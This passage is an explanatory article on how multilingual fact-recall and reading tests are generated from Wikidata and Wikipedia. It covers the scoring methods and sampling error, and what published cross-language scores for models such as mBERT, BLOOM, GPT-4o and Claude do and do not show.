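# Multilingual test sets built automatically from Wikidata and Wikipedia, and what cross-language scores show

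## What Wikidata and Wikipedia offer, and what a comparison between languages assumes

Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions better in some languages than in others. To measure the difference, researchers ask a model a set of questions in each language and count the correct answers. Writing the questions by hand in even ten languages is slow and expensive, so many researchers use software to generate them from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and Wikipedia, the online encyclopedia. Comparing a score in Swahili with a score in English is harder than obtaining the scores, because several things besides the model's ability can change along with the language.

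### How Wikidata stores a fact

Volunteers write and correct Wikidata, as they do Wikipedia. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts both, launched Wikidata in October 2012. Its basic unit is the entity, which may be a person, a country, a film or a chemical element. Each entity has one identifier, which is the same in every language. France is Q142 and Paris is Q90. Relations between entities, which Wikidata calls "properties", also have identifiers, and the property "capital" is P36. An editor records that Paris is the capital of France by going to the entry for Q142 and adding a statement that pairs P36 with Q90.

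Researchers write such a statement as a triple of subject, relation and object, as in (France, capital, Paris). The English words are only for the reader's convenience, since the database stores the three identifiers. By early 2025 Wikidata contained about 1.65 billion statements.

Wikidata stores names separately. For each language, an entity can have a label, which is its main name, and any number of aliases, which are alternative names. The label of Q90 is "Paris" in English, "Pariisi" in Finnish and "Παρίσι" in Greek, and "City of Light" is the sort of name that editors enter as an English alias. Properties also have labels, so P36 is "capital" in English and "pääkaupunki" in Finnish. An entity also has sitelinks, each leading to the article about it in one language edition of Wikipedia. Researchers often count an entity's sitelinks to estimate how well known it is. Paris has hundreds,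 while Guéret, the capital of the French department of Creuse, has far fewer.

To build a test, a researcher requests every pair of entities that P36 connects, writes a template such as "What is the capital of [X]?", and fills the gap with the subject's label. The object's label is the correct answer. An item here is one question with its correct answer, in one language. (Wikidata's editors use "item" for an entity's entry.) With a template and labels in Finnish, the same triple yields a Finnish item.

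### What a Wikipedia edition is

Wikipedia began in English on 15 January 2001. German and Catalan editions followed on 16 March of that year and a French one a week later, and by December 2026 there were 348 active editions. Each has its own editors and articles. Editors sometimes translate an article from another edition, but later changes to one version are not automatically made to the other. The French and English articles on Paris therefore differ in length, emphasis and which facts they include.

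The number of articles in a Wikipedia edition is a poor guide to how much people have written in it. Waray, a language of the Philippines with about 3.6 million speakers, has the 17th-largest Wikipedia, at 1,267,000 articles. It has only about 80 active users, and a program named Lsjbot generated most of the articles.

### Why test makers use these sources

Wikidata and Wikipedia appeal to test makers partly because their contents are free to reuse. Wikidata's are in the public domain under a licence called CC0, so anyone may copy, alter and publish them without asking. Wikipedia's text may also be reused, provided that the user credits the source and releases any adapted text on the same terms. The larger attraction is the number of questions they can supply. The world has roughly 195 countries, so a single relation, such as a country's capital, and one template in each of 100 languages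 would give some 19,500 items if all the labels exist. The data also includes the answers, so test makers don't have to pay examiners to determine them. The languages are far from equally well covered, though, which affects the questions a test maker can ask in each.

These tests differ in whether the model sees a text. In a closed-book test the model gets only the question, such as "What is the capital of France?", and has to answer from what it learned in training. In an open-book test it also gets a passage that contains the answer, such as a paragraph from the article on France. A low closed-book score in Swahili may mean that the model lacks the fact or cannot retrieve it when the question is in Swahili. A low open-book score suggests that the model has trouble reading Swahili.

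The other choice is where the questions come from. Parallel items are the same questions in several languages. Items generated from one list of triples are parallel by construction, and so are translations of an English test. A native benchmark is a test that people wrote in the language itself, such as a set of questions from a national school examination. Native benchmarks avoid awkward translations and can ask about what speakers of the language learn, but the questions then differ between languages such as Hindi and Tamil.

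### The scores that developers publish

Companies that build language models already publish scores by language, mostly on translated tests. One of the newest tables, in Anthropic's documentation page *Multilingual support*, covers 15 languages and includes Claude Fable 5.2, which the company announced on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The table uses Global-MMLU, which is based on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), an English multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. Global-MMLU extends MMLU to 42 languages through a mixture of machine translation, professional translation and human correction. Anthropic gives each score as a percentage of the same model's English score.

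An earlier version of the table covered older models and used a different test, made of MMLU questions that professional translators had put into 14 languages. The two versions side by side, for five of the languages, look like this:

| Share of the model's English score | Sonnet 4.5 (earlier test) | Sonnet 5.5 (Global-MMLU) | Haiku 4.5 (earlier test) | Haiku 5.5 (Global-MMLU) | Fable 5.2 (Global-MMLU) |
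|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 98.2% | 99.0% | 96.4% | 98.1% | 99.8% |
| Hindi | 96.7% | 98.5% | 92.4% | 96.6% | 99.4% |
| Bengali | 95.4% | 97.2% | 90.4% | 95.4% | 99.2% |
| Swahili | 91.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% | 94.0% | 99.2% |
| Yoruba | 79.7% | 93.6% | 52.7% | 87.0% | 98.5% |

Haiku, the smallest model in both versions, went from scoring about half as high in Yoruba as in English to scoring 87% as high. A new set of translations seems unlikely to produce a rise that large, so most of it is presumably real improvement. The Spanish scores rose by less than two points, and the change of test could account for all of that. Anthropic had also run the earlier models with a different reasoning setting.

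When scores are near the top of the scale, expressing a language's score as a percentage of the English score makes the two languages look more alike than comparing their error rates does. Suppose a model scores 95% in English and 98.5% of that, or 93.6%, in Yoruba. The gap is only 1.4 points, but the share of wrong answers is more than a quarter higher in Yoruba, at 6.4% compared with 5.0%.

Other documents give only averages. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Fable 5.1 averages 94.0% on Global-MMLU over 42 languages, against 93.6% for Fable 5. It is hard to judge a model's performance in any one language from such an average. If a model lost ten points in Yoruba and its other 41 scores stayed the same, its average would fall by about a quarter of a point. Google likewise lists one figure per model for its Gemma 4 family on MMMLU,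 a multilingual version of MMLU, and the highest is 88.4%.

The same system card includes a second test, MILU, that is closer to a native benchmark. It covers ten languages of India plus English and draws largely on Indian examinations. Fable 5.1 averaged 93.0% on MILU, one point below its Global-MMLU average. Readers can infer almost nothing about the model's performance in Indian languages from this difference, because the two tests differ in their questions as well as their languages.

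### What a language gap is made of

A language gap is the difference between a model's scores in two languages on tests that are meant to be equivalent. It helps to write it as a sum:

observed gap = capability + items + wording + marking + chance

Readers usually think of capability, the first of the five terms in the score gap. If a model names the capital of France in English but not in Yoruba, because it understands Yoruba poorly or cannot retrieve the fact when asked in Yoruba, the gap reflects a real limitation of the model. The other four terms come from the test, and a reader who sees only the two scores cannot separate them from capability.

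The items term arises when the two languages do not get the same questions. If a test maker keeps every triple whose subject and object have labels in the language, the English set may contain both (France, capital, Paris) and (Creuse, capital, Guéret), while the Yoruba set contains only the first. The Yoruba set is then easier, and the gap comes out too small. Parallel items remove most of this term, provided that every question is kept in every language. Anthropic's table excludes questions that the company's safety classifiers blocked or that went unanswered, up to 1.7% of the total for any one score. In the worst case, the model would have got every excluded Yoruba question wrong, and its score on the full set would be about 1.6 points lower, slightly more than the whole 1.4-point gap in the example above. The worst case is unlikely, and much the same questions may be excluded in every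 language, but neither can be confirmed from the table.

Wording can affect scores even when the facts are identical. The French template "La capitale de [X] est" works for Cuba but not for France, which needs "de la France". A model may well answer correctly anyway, but clumsy or ambiguous questions lower scores somewhat, especially in languages where names change form with their role in the sentence. Bad translations also lower scores on tests first written in English.

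Marking means deciding whether an answer counts as correct. If the answer key for the Greek item holds only "Παρίσι" and the model replies "Paris" in Latin letters, a program that compares the two strings will mark the answer wrong, although the model named the right city. Wikidata aliases help, but only in languages where editors have entered them. Multiple-choice tests such as Global-MMLU avoid most of this trouble because the model only has to pick a letter.

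The sum is a simplification because its terms can interact. For example, a badly worded question may make a weak model answer wrongly without affecting a strong one. This could explain part of the difference between Haiku and Fable in Yoruba.

### How large chance can be

The last term is the only one with a standard formula. A test is a sample of the questions that its maker could have asked, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* items correctly, and the items are independent draws from a larger pool, the standard error of the score is

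SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

A single item, scored 1 or 0, has variance *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of a correct answer, and averaging *n* independent items divides the variance by *n*. For a model that gets 95% of 250 items right, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 250) = 0.0138, or about 1.4 points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, from 92.3% to 97.7%. MGSM, a translated test of school mathematics, has 250 questions per language, and researchers have since corrected its faulty items.

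Both scores have sampling error, so the gap between them does too. For two separate samples of 250 items with scores near 95%, the standard error of the difference is √2 × 1.4, or about 1.9 points, so a gap of less than about four points could easily be due to chance.

Parallel items give a more precise estimate of the gap between languages, because the questions that the model gets right in both languages or wrong in both cancel out. Let *b* be the number of items that it gets right only in English and *c* the number that it gets right only in the other language. The gap is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is approximately √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*. If a model gets 238 of 250 parallel items right in English and 230 in Finnish, with *b* = 12 and *c* = 4, the gap is 3.2 points and its standard error is 1.6, which is about the usual threshold of significance. A reader who had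 only the two totals and treated them as separate samples would have calculated a standard error of 2.2 points and dismissed the gap as noise. This is a good reason for developers to publish results item by item.

Small tests are common in languages with few resources. Etori, Kanepajs and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 112 MMLU questions in Latvian and in Giriama, a language of Kenya. When people edited the machine translations into Latvian, scores rose slightly but not by a statistically significant amount. With 112 questions, each one counts for 0.9 percentage points. The standard error of an 80% score is 3.8 points, so the test could have missed a real improvement of two or three points.

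Test sets from Wikidata seldom have this problem, since generating more items takes almost no effort. With 10,000 items and 95% correct, the standard error falls to 0.2 points. That figure assumes the items are independent, but items from one template are not, because any fault in the template recurs in all of them. Generating more questions does not reduce the terms for wording and marking, or any bias in the choice of items. A researcher who generates 10,000 French items from "La capitale de [X] est" will measure the gap between French and English very precisely, but that gap will include the effect of the missing article.

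## Fact-recall tests generated from Wikidata

The simplest test to make from Wikidata is a closed-book test of single facts, in which the model has to supply the object of a triple. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first influential one, LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), which is in English only. Most later multilingual recall tests use its procedure, and several also reuse its triples.

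### From a triple to an item

Building a test from Wikidata takes seven steps. The triple (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw), which Wikidata stores as (Q7186, P19, Q270), can illustrate all of them in English, French and Russian.

1. Choose the relations. Relations with one object per subject are the easiest to mark. A person has one place of birth, but a country can border on ten others, and a test that asks for a neighbour has to accept all of them.
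2. Choose the triples. Wikidata records a place of birth for millions of people, so the test maker needs a rule for taking some of them. One rule favours people with long Wikipedia articles, and another takes the same number from each part of the world.
3. Fetch the labels. The software requests the names of Q7186 and Q270 in each language. If the Russian label of one of them is missing, the test maker drops the triple from the Russian set alone or, to keep the items parallel, from every set.
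4. Write the templates. The test maker writes "[X] was born in [Y]" and gets French and Russian versions from native speakers or from a translation program.
5. Fill the templates. The software replaces [X] with the subject's label and leaves [Y] open. Plain replacement can produce bad grammar. The French participle is "né" for a man and "née" for a woman, the Russian verb also changes with gender, and the Russian name for Warsaw changes from "Варшава" to "Варшаве" after the preposition.
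6. Build the answer key. It holds the object's label and, in a careful test, its aliases and any other object that Wikidata lists for the same subject and relation.
7. Collect wrong candidates, if the scoring method needs them. The usual source is the objects of the other triples with the same relation, here other people's birthplaces.

| Language | Item | Correct answer | Wrong candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
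| English | Marie Curie was born in … | Warsaw | Rome, Vienna |
| French | Marie Curie est née à … | Varsovie | Rome, Vienne |
| Russian | Мария Склодовская-Кюри родилась в … | Варшаве | Риме, Вене |

### Ranking candidates or generating an answer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token that could fill a gap or come next. LAMA uses these probabilities directly. Petroni and colleagues tested several models, including BERT, a 2018 Google model trained to fill in hidden words. They had each model rank about 21,000 tokens for the gap and counted the item as correct if the right object came first, a measure called precision at 1 (P@1). For "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in …", the larger version of BERT ranked Rome slightly above the correct answer, Florence, so the item counted as wrong.

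Over *n* items in a language L, the score is

accuracy(L) = (1/*n*) × Σ *cᵢ*(L)

where *cᵢ*(L) is 1 if the model answers item *i* correctly in L and 0 if it does not. Petroni and colleagues calculated it for each relation and then averaged over relations, so a relation with 20 items counts as much as one with 1,000.

When all tokens compete, a model can fail because it predicts the wrong kind of thing. Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (2021), in *Multilingual LAMA*, noticed that mBERT, a version of BERT that Google trained on the 104 largest Wikipedias, tended to predict a year for "[X] was born in …". They therefore had the model rank only the objects that occur with the same relation in the test, an approach they call typed querying. They also had to compare names of different lengths, since "Hamburg" is one token for mBERT but the French "Hambourg" is two. Their score for a name *e* of *l*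 tokens is the average log probability of its tokens:

score(*e*) = (1/*l*) × Σ log P(token *i* of *e* | template with *l* gaps)

For answers of several tokens, typed querying raised the average P@1 from 0.03 to 0.17. Some of that rise comes from an easier task, because random guessing among ten candidates is right 10% of the time. The average log probability is also biased, since the same name can be common in one language and rare in another.

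Chatbots don't choose from a list, so a test closer to ordinary use has the model write an answer, which a program compares with the key. Keleg and Magdy (2023), in *DLAMA*, tested GPT-3.5 on a few relations and accepted any reply that contained a valid object. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) gave each model three worked examples, let it write up to ten tokens, and accepted the output only if it began with the correct answer. Both rules misgrade some answers. If the key is "Niger", a plain comparison of characters would pass "Nigeria" under either rule, while "The answer is Niger" would fail the stricter one.

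### Why overlap depends on accuracy

Two equal scores could mean that a model knows the same facts in both languages, or different ones. Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *X-FACTR*, measured this by the overlap of correct answers:

overlap(A, B) = (items correct in both A and B) / (items correct in A or B or both)

If a model's errors in two languages are independent, the overlap between the items it gets right in each depends entirely on its accuracy. Suppose such a model answers 900 of 1,000 parallel items correctly in each language. It will be right in both languages on about 810 items and in at least one on about 990, an overlap of 82%. A weaker model that gets 300 right in each language is expected to be right in both on 90 items and in at least one on 510, an overlap of 18%.

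Unequal accuracy also limits how high the overlap can be. If a model gets 800 items right in English and 400 in Greek, the overlap can't exceed 400/800, or 50%, even if it also gets those 400 items right in English.

These baselines change how to interpret some published results. Jiang and colleagues found that half of the facts mBERT recalled were correct in only one language, and that the most similar pair, English and Dutch, had an overlap of 34%. They took this as a sign that little knowledge is shared. But mBERT's accuracy was below 15% in every language. If accuracy were 15% in both languages and correct answers were independent, the overlap would be about 8%, so 34% is about four times the overlap expected by chance. Part of the excess comes from easy items, since the few facts that mBERT got right in more than five languages usually had an object whose name is part of the subject's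 name.

The overlap also ignores shared mistakes. If a model places Marie Curie's birth in Paris whether the question is in English or French, its answers are consistent, though wrong. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, proposed a measure, RankC, that compares the model's whole ranking of the candidates in two languages and makes no use of the answer key. For a question with *N* candidates it is

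Σ *wⱼ* × P@*j*, with *wⱼ* = *e*^(−*j*) / Σ *e*^(−*k*)

Here P@*j* is the share of the top *j* candidates in one language that are also among the top *j* in the other, and both sums run from 1 to *N*. With ten candidates, the first three weights are 0.63, 0.23 and 0.09, so most of the score depends on whether the top candidates match. If a model ranks Paris, Warsaw, Vienna in English and Warsaw, Paris, Vienna in French, P@1 is 0 and P@2 and P@3 are both 1, which gives a score of 0.33.

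RankC depends less on accuracy than the overlap does, but high accuracy still raises it, because a model that is right in both languages ranks the same candidate first in both. Qi and colleagues nevertheless describe it as independent of accuracy. Two random rankings of ten candidates score about 16% on average. BLOOM-3b, an open model with 3 billion parameters, averaged 25% over pairs of languages.

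### From LAMA to KLAR

The largest version of BERT answered 32.3% of LAMA's Wikidata items correctly, compared with 22.0% for a baseline that always gave the relation's most frequent objects. BERT's accuracy was 74.5% on one-to-one relations, such as countries and their capitals, and 24.3% on many-to-many relations.

LAMA includes only facts whose answer is a single token. In a multilingual test, this rule would be a problem because it would keep "Hamburg" but drop the French "Hambourg". Jiang and colleagues therefore allowed answers of more than one token in X-FACTR, their test for 23 languages, and more than 75% of its facts have such answers. They also wrote templates with grammatical instructions. The Russian template for "was born in" lists the masculine, feminine and neuter forms of the verb and specifies a case for each name. Software looks up the person's gender in Wikidata, picks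 the verb form and inflects the names. Native speakers judged 88% of the resulting sentences natural and correct.

Longer answers are harder to test because BERT and similar models need to know how many gaps to fill. X-FACTR tried each length up to a limit and kept the model's most confident answer. Giving mBERT the right number of gaps raised its accuracy by an average of 75% in relative terms, so some of the failures in X-FACTR came from not producing an answer of the right length.

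Kassner and colleagues covered more languages by translating the templates with Google Translate. In the 14 languages that their test, mLAMA, shares with X-FACTR, the machine-translated templates did about as well as X-FACTR's carefully made ones. They took entity names from Wikidata and Google's entity database, and kept the 53 languages in which they could translate more than 20% of the triples. On average, they translated 43% of the triples in these languages. Because the set of triples differed between languages, they divided mBERT's score in each language by its English score on the same triples. The result was below 60% in 32 of the 53 languages.

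They also found that the language of the question biased mBERT's answers towards the country where that language is spoken. When asked where various things had been created, mBERT answered Japan most often in English and Italy most often in Italian. Taking the most common answer across languages raised P@1 to 41.1%, from 35.0% in English alone, so mBERT could produce some correct answers in other languages that it didn't give in English.

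All these tests took their Wikidata triples from T-REx, which automatically matched triples to the introductions of English Wikipedia articles. Keleg and Magdy checked 26 of the relations and found that 63.6% of LAMA's triples, and 62.7% of X-FACTR's, concerned 21 Western countries. For DLAMA, their own test, they queried Wikidata directly and restricted the subjects to chosen groups of countries. They ranked the triples by the length of the subject's longest Wikipedia article, took up to 1,000 per relation from each group, and discarded any without a label in every language tested. They also accepted broader answers, such as "English" where Wikidata has "American English".

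Balancing the facts narrowed the gap between the English and Arabic models. On mLAMA, an English BERT scored 37.9% and an Arabic one 24.4%, a gap of 13.5 points. On DLAMA's Arab and Western facts, the English model scored 29.6% and the Arabic one 27.7%, a gap of 1.9 points. Each model did better on facts from its own part of the world, with the Arabic model scoring 33.6% on Arab facts and 23.0% on Western ones. Because these are two different models, the figures don't isolate the effect of language, but they do show that the choice of triples can produce most of a gap. The balance was also imperfect, since Wikidata yielded 1,000 Western triples but only 127 Arab ones for the relation between a television programme and its original network.

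To make BMLAMA strictly parallel, Qi and colleagues kept only the questions from X-FACTR and mLAMA that were available in every language. This left 6,792 questions in the 17-language version and 3,070 in the 53-language version. The four sizes of BLOOM they tested scored between 21% and 26% on average. These scores are less impressive than they look because each question has only about ten candidate answers. The largest model has five times as many parameters as the smallest, but its RankC was only two points higher.

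Schott, Furman and Bhat (2023), in *Polyglot or Not?*, paired each of 303,000 statements in 20 languages with false versions, such as Paris being the capital of Italy. Their program counts a fact as known if

P(true object | prompt) / average P(false object | prompt) > 1

This criterion is lenient when a fact has several false versions. If a model gives Warsaw a probability of 0.20, Paris 0.30, Vienna 0.02 and Rome 0.01, the average for the false cities is 0.11 and the ratio is 1.8. Marie Curie's birthplace then counts as known, though the model gives Paris a higher probability than Warsaw. Random guessing would score 50%. LLaMA-33B, which Meta released in 2023, averaged 79.3% over the 20 languages, with lower scores in those that use the Cyrillic alphabet. The other four models scored between 52.5% and 62.0%. Schott and colleagues could not test GPT-4 because OpenAI did not release its token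 probabilities. An average fact appears in only 12 of the 20 languages, so the languages are not all tested on the same facts.

By then most new models wrote text from left to right, which made a gap in the middle of a sentence awkward for them. In Japanese, for instance, the verb comes last, so a birthplace would come before it. *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) solved this in its test, KLAR, by asking a question and adding "The answer is:", so that the answer always comes at the end. The researchers selected 2,619 parallel triples from BMLAMA and removed relations with several correct answers. They translated the templates with GPT-3.5, then checked them by hand, by translating them back, or both.

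They also marked the whole answer, whereas earlier studies had often checked only its first token. In Chinese, the names of South America and Antarctica begin with the same token, so when BLOOM gave South America as the continent of Vinson Massif, the highest mountain in Antarctica, a first-token check would have counted the answer as correct. Marking the whole answer can still reject a correct one because of grammar. A natural Russian reply to "Where was Marie Curie born?" is "в Варшаве", which does not match the label "Варшава". Wang and colleagues ran KLAR on LLaMA2-7B and BLOOM-560M and found the lowest overlaps for languages with non-Latin scripts, such as Arabic, Chinese and Korean. Lower accuracy in those languages would also lower the overlap, so the overlaps alone don't show how much knowledge the model shares between languages.

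| Test set | Made by | Languages | Relations | Triples | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA (Wikidata part) | Petroni and colleagues | 1 | 41 | 34,039 | Ranking of all tokens |
| X-FACTR | Jiang and colleagues | 23 | 46 | Up to 1,000 per relation | Gap filled freely, aliases accepted |
| mLAMA | Kassner and colleagues | 53 | 44 | 37,498 in English, fewer elsewhere | Ranking of typed candidates |
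| DLAMA | Keleg and Magdy | 4 | 20 | 78,259 | Ranking of typed candidates |
| BMLAMA | Qi and colleagues | 17 or 53 | 41 or 30 | 6,792 or 3,070 | Ranking of about ten candidates |
| Polyglot or Not | Schott and colleagues | 20 | 31 | 26,254 in English, fewer elsewhere | True object against false ones |
| KLAR | Wang and colleagues | 17 | 20 | 2,619 | Written answer, marked whole |

### Newer models

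The scores so far are for models from 2018 to 2023, so they are a poor guide to the systems people use in late 2026. Researchers still use the tests, mostly on open models. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) tested 12 models from the Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OLMo families on all of KLAR. The 2026 study of contextually mediated recall tested nine models on only 1,742 of KLAR's facts, from nine relations, in five languages. KLAR scores from different papers may therefore be based on different questions.

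Developers can also train on a test's facts, since anyone can generate them from Wikidata. *PolyFact* (2026) compares training methods meant to make a model answer consistently across languages, and uses KLAR as one of its tests. The researchers found 157 of KLAR's 2,619 facts in their own training set and removed them from the test. Leaving them in could have raised a model's KLAR score by up to six points without any improvement on other facts. *SWORD* (2026) tests whether models reject false statements made by distorting Wikidata facts, and also reports inconsistencies between languages.

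*FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models with questions on 2,000 facts. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, answered wrongly 22.4% of the time in English, 35.7% in languages with moderate resources and 44.1% in languages with few. The error rates for Qwen-2.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, were 27.8%, 39.2% and 48.3%. The researchers sampled the facts by language group, so the groups may not have had the same questions, and some of the increase in errors may come from harder questions. Newer models have probably narrowed these gaps, judging by the Yoruba scores in Anthropic's table, but those scores come from Global-MMLU, which is multiple-choice, unlike this test.

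### Tying facts to text, and marking free text

The 2,000 facts are a sample from FactNet, which links 1.7 billion Wikidata statements to the places in 316 Wikipedia editions that express them. For each edition, software follows the sitelink to the subject's article and searches it for the object. It looks for a link to the object's article, a matching infobox field, or a literal value such as a date, and records the exact location of each match. For Marie Curie's birthplace, Warsaw, it might find the link to "Varsovie" in a sentence of the French article.

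With such links, a test maker can turn a closed-book item into an open-book one by giving the model the sentence. A researcher can also check whether a fact that a model misses in Swahili appears in the Swahili Wikipedia, which bears on whether the model could have learned it in that language. People checked 4,200 links and found 92.1% correct overall, 93.8% in the best-resourced languages and 88.3% in the least-resourced. Omissions are a larger problem. Shen and colleagues estimate that the software misses 17% of the facts it should find in the best-resourced languages and 36% in the least-resourced, often because an article words the fact differently. A missing link in Swahili is therefore weak evidence that the fact is missing from the Swahili Wikipedia.

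Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MAKIEval*, used Wikidata to mark short texts that seven models wrote in 13 languages on everyday topics, such as a person from Spain having dinner. GPT-4o-mini picked out the dishes, books and other cultural items. A program then looked up each name among Wikidata's labels and aliases, first in the language of the prompt, then in English. Some names are ambiguous (for example, "lemon" is a film as well as a fruit), so the program also checked what kind of thing each entry describes.

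Once a Hindi and an English text have been converted to lists of identifiers, a program can compare them without translation. Zhao and colleagues measured how specific the entities were, how many different entities appeared, what share belonged to the country in the prompt, and how far two languages agreed. They calculated agreement with the overlap formula, using entities in place of correct answers. If one language yields dishes A, B and C and another yields B, C and D, they share two of the four different dishes, so the agreement is 50%.

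The models tended to show more cultural knowledge in English. How specific their items were depended on the language of the prompt and barely on the country it mentioned. The scoring may have favored English, though. A dish with no Hindi label or alias isn't counted unless its name matches an English entry, so gaps in Wikidata's Hindi vocabulary can look like gaps in the model's.

### One wording, a few relations

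Petroni and colleagues argued that a recall test gives a lower bound on what a model knows, because a different template might elicit facts that theirs missed. This is reasonable for a single score, except that a model can also guess. For example, it can guess that a person with an Italian-sounding name was born in Italy. When Kassner and colleagues used a subset of LAMA without such easy items, the English BERT's score fell from 38.5% to 29.0%.

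The argument does not carry over to a comparison between languages, because the difference between two lower bounds can be larger or smaller than the true difference. Suppose that a model could answer 80% of the questions in both English and Swahili if each were put in the best possible way. If the English template elicits 75% and the Swahili one 55%, the measured gap is 20 points even though the model knows equally much in both languages. The scores show how many of the listed facts the model recalled in each language when asked in that particular way.

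Fact-recall tests don't measure how well a model writes. Zhao and colleagues first tried Hausa and Yoruba but dropped them because the open models' texts were very poor and often unrelated to the prompt. A ranking test would still have produced a score for those models, since it only needs probabilities for a list of names. Fact-recall tests also don't measure reasoning, because each item requires recalling one stored fact, whereas Global-MMLU includes questions that take several steps.

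The relations tested are also a narrow sample of knowledge. KLAR has 20, while the statements in FactNet use about 12,100. The choice of relations can affect the score as much as the language does. In English, GPT-4o got 12.8% of FactNet's geographic facts wrong and 34.2% of those involving dates and times. That gap is about as large as the one between its error rates in English and in the languages with the fewest resources.

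## Question sets generated from Wikipedia articles

Templates restrict a recall test to facts that fit a fill-in-the-blank sentence. For a wider range of questions, a test maker can give a language model a Wikipedia article and ask it to write them. Most such sets are open-book, meaning the tested model sees the source text when it answers. The method needs no templates or labels and works for any language that has a Wikipedia. But the quality of the questions depends on how well the model that writes them knows each language, so a low score in Yoruba can come from faulty questions as well as from poor reading.

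### How MultiWikiQA makes an item

Smart (2025), in *MultiWikiQA*, used this method for 306 languages. The procedure has five steps.

1. Take the articles from a copy of Wikipedia dated 1 November 2023. Software divides the Mandarin articles into Simplified and Traditional, and the Portuguese ones into European and Brazilian.
2. Give Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, one article and ask for 2 to 10 questions, depending on its length. The answers must be short and copied exactly from the text. The instructions are in English, but they tell the model that the only language it knows is, for example, Faroese.
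3. Discard every item whose answer does not appear word for word in the article.
4. Give the model the question without the article, and ask it to reword the question as much as possible while keeping the meaning.
5. Stop at 5,000 items per language, or earlier if the articles run out.

If an article contains the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and moved to Paris in 1891", the model might write "Where was Marie Curie born?", with the answer "Warsaw", and then reword the question as "Which city was Marie Curie's birthplace?" The check in step 3 removes answers that the model invented or translated, but it would not remove the wrong answer "Paris", because that word also appears in the article.

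Smart has a model reword the questions because questions written from a text tend to reuse its words, which lets a program find the answer by matching strings. The idea and most of the prompts come from *FoQA*, a Faroese test by Simonsen, Nielsen and Einarsson (2025). In their example, the text mentions that Jane Smith is an executive with a red bike, and "What colour is Jane Smith's bike?" becomes "What colour is the executive's bicycle?" But the model sees only the question when it rewords it, so it can replace "bike" with "bicycle" but can't know that Jane Smith is an executive. Simonsen and colleagues did not measure whether rewording made the questions harder.

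The finished set has 1,220,757 items. In 101 languages, the articles ran out before Gemini reached 5,000 items. Cheyenne has only 25 and Cree 33.

### Scores in 261 languages

Smart tested six models on the 261 languages that had at least 1,024 training items, 32 validation items and 128 test items. Four of the models generate text. They are two versions each of Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), and Smart gave them two worked examples before each question. The other two, XLM-RoBERTa-large and Multilingual-E5-large, are much smaller BERT-type models, which Smart trained on the training items in each language.

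The score is F1, which gives partial credit for an answer that shares words with the key. It combines two shares:

precision = shared words / words in the model's answer

recall = shared words / words in the key

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the answer key is "7 November 1867" and the model answers "November 1867", precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. If it answers "She was born on 7 November 1867", recall is 1 but precision is only 3/7, and F1 falls to 0.6, although the answer is complete. A model that answers in full sentences therefore scores lower than one that copies only the phrase.

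Average F1 across the 261 languages ranged from 20.2% for XLM-RoBERTa to 55.8% for the version of Mistral trained to follow instructions. These are small models from 2025 or earlier, so the averages are a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026. The differences between languages are more useful because they show what kind of test this is.

| F1 | Mistral Small 3.1 Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Multilingual-E5-large |
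|---|---|---|---|
| Welsh | 90.6% | 89.2% | 49.4% |
| Swahili | 79.4% | 72.8% | 30.0% |
| English | 78.5% | 71.4% | 30.6% |
| Waray | 58.5% | 48.8% | 59.0% |
| Japanese | 47.4% | 41.5% | 17.8% |
| Yoruba | 45.2% | 51.0% | 16.0% |
| Tibetan | 0.9% | 3.6% | 0.0% |

All three models in the table score much higher in Welsh than in English. It is more likely that the Welsh items are easier than that Mistral, for example, understands Welsh better than English, since there is vastly more English text to train on. Each language has questions about its own articles, so the items are not parallel, and differences in their difficulty contribute fully to the language gap.

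Lsjbot's articles, which make up most of the Waray Wikipedia, repeat the same sentence patterns, so a small model trained on a thousand Waray items can probably learn where the answer usually is. This may be why Multilingual-E5 did as well as Mistral in Waray, though it scored less than half as high as Mistral in English. Some small editions also contain poor-quality text, which would affect the scores in other ways.

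The scoring method may lower the Japanese scores. The usual F1 program, written for an English test, separates words at spaces. Japanese has no spaces between words, so the program would treat each answer as one word and give no partial credit. If Smart's evaluation used such a program, part of the gap between Japanese and English comes from the scoring. The Tibetan scores are easier to interpret because strict marking alone could hardly produce scores near zero. Either the models cannot read Tibetan or nearly all of the items are faulty, and the first seems more likely.

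Sampling error is also larger than the number of items suggests, because questions from one article are not independent. If an article is badly written or unusually simple, all its questions will be hard or easy together. For *m* test questions per article, with a correlation of ρ between the results for questions on the same article, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

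At 2 to 10 questions per article, a set of 5,000 questions comes from only about 500 to 2,500 articles. With five questions per article and a correlation of 0.1 between results on questions from the same article, the variance of the average score is 1.4 times what it would be if the questions were independent, which makes the standard error 18% larger.

The models may also have answered some questions from memory. Wikipedia is a standard source of training data, and the Mistral and Llama models came out after November 2023, so they had probably seen many of the articles. A model that remembers Marie Curie's birthplace can answer a question about it without reading the article. Memory probably helps most in English, where many other texts repeat the same facts, and this would widen the gap between English and smaller languages. Asking the same questions without the articles would show how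 much of each score comes from memory, but Smart's evaluation did not include this test.

### The quality of the questions
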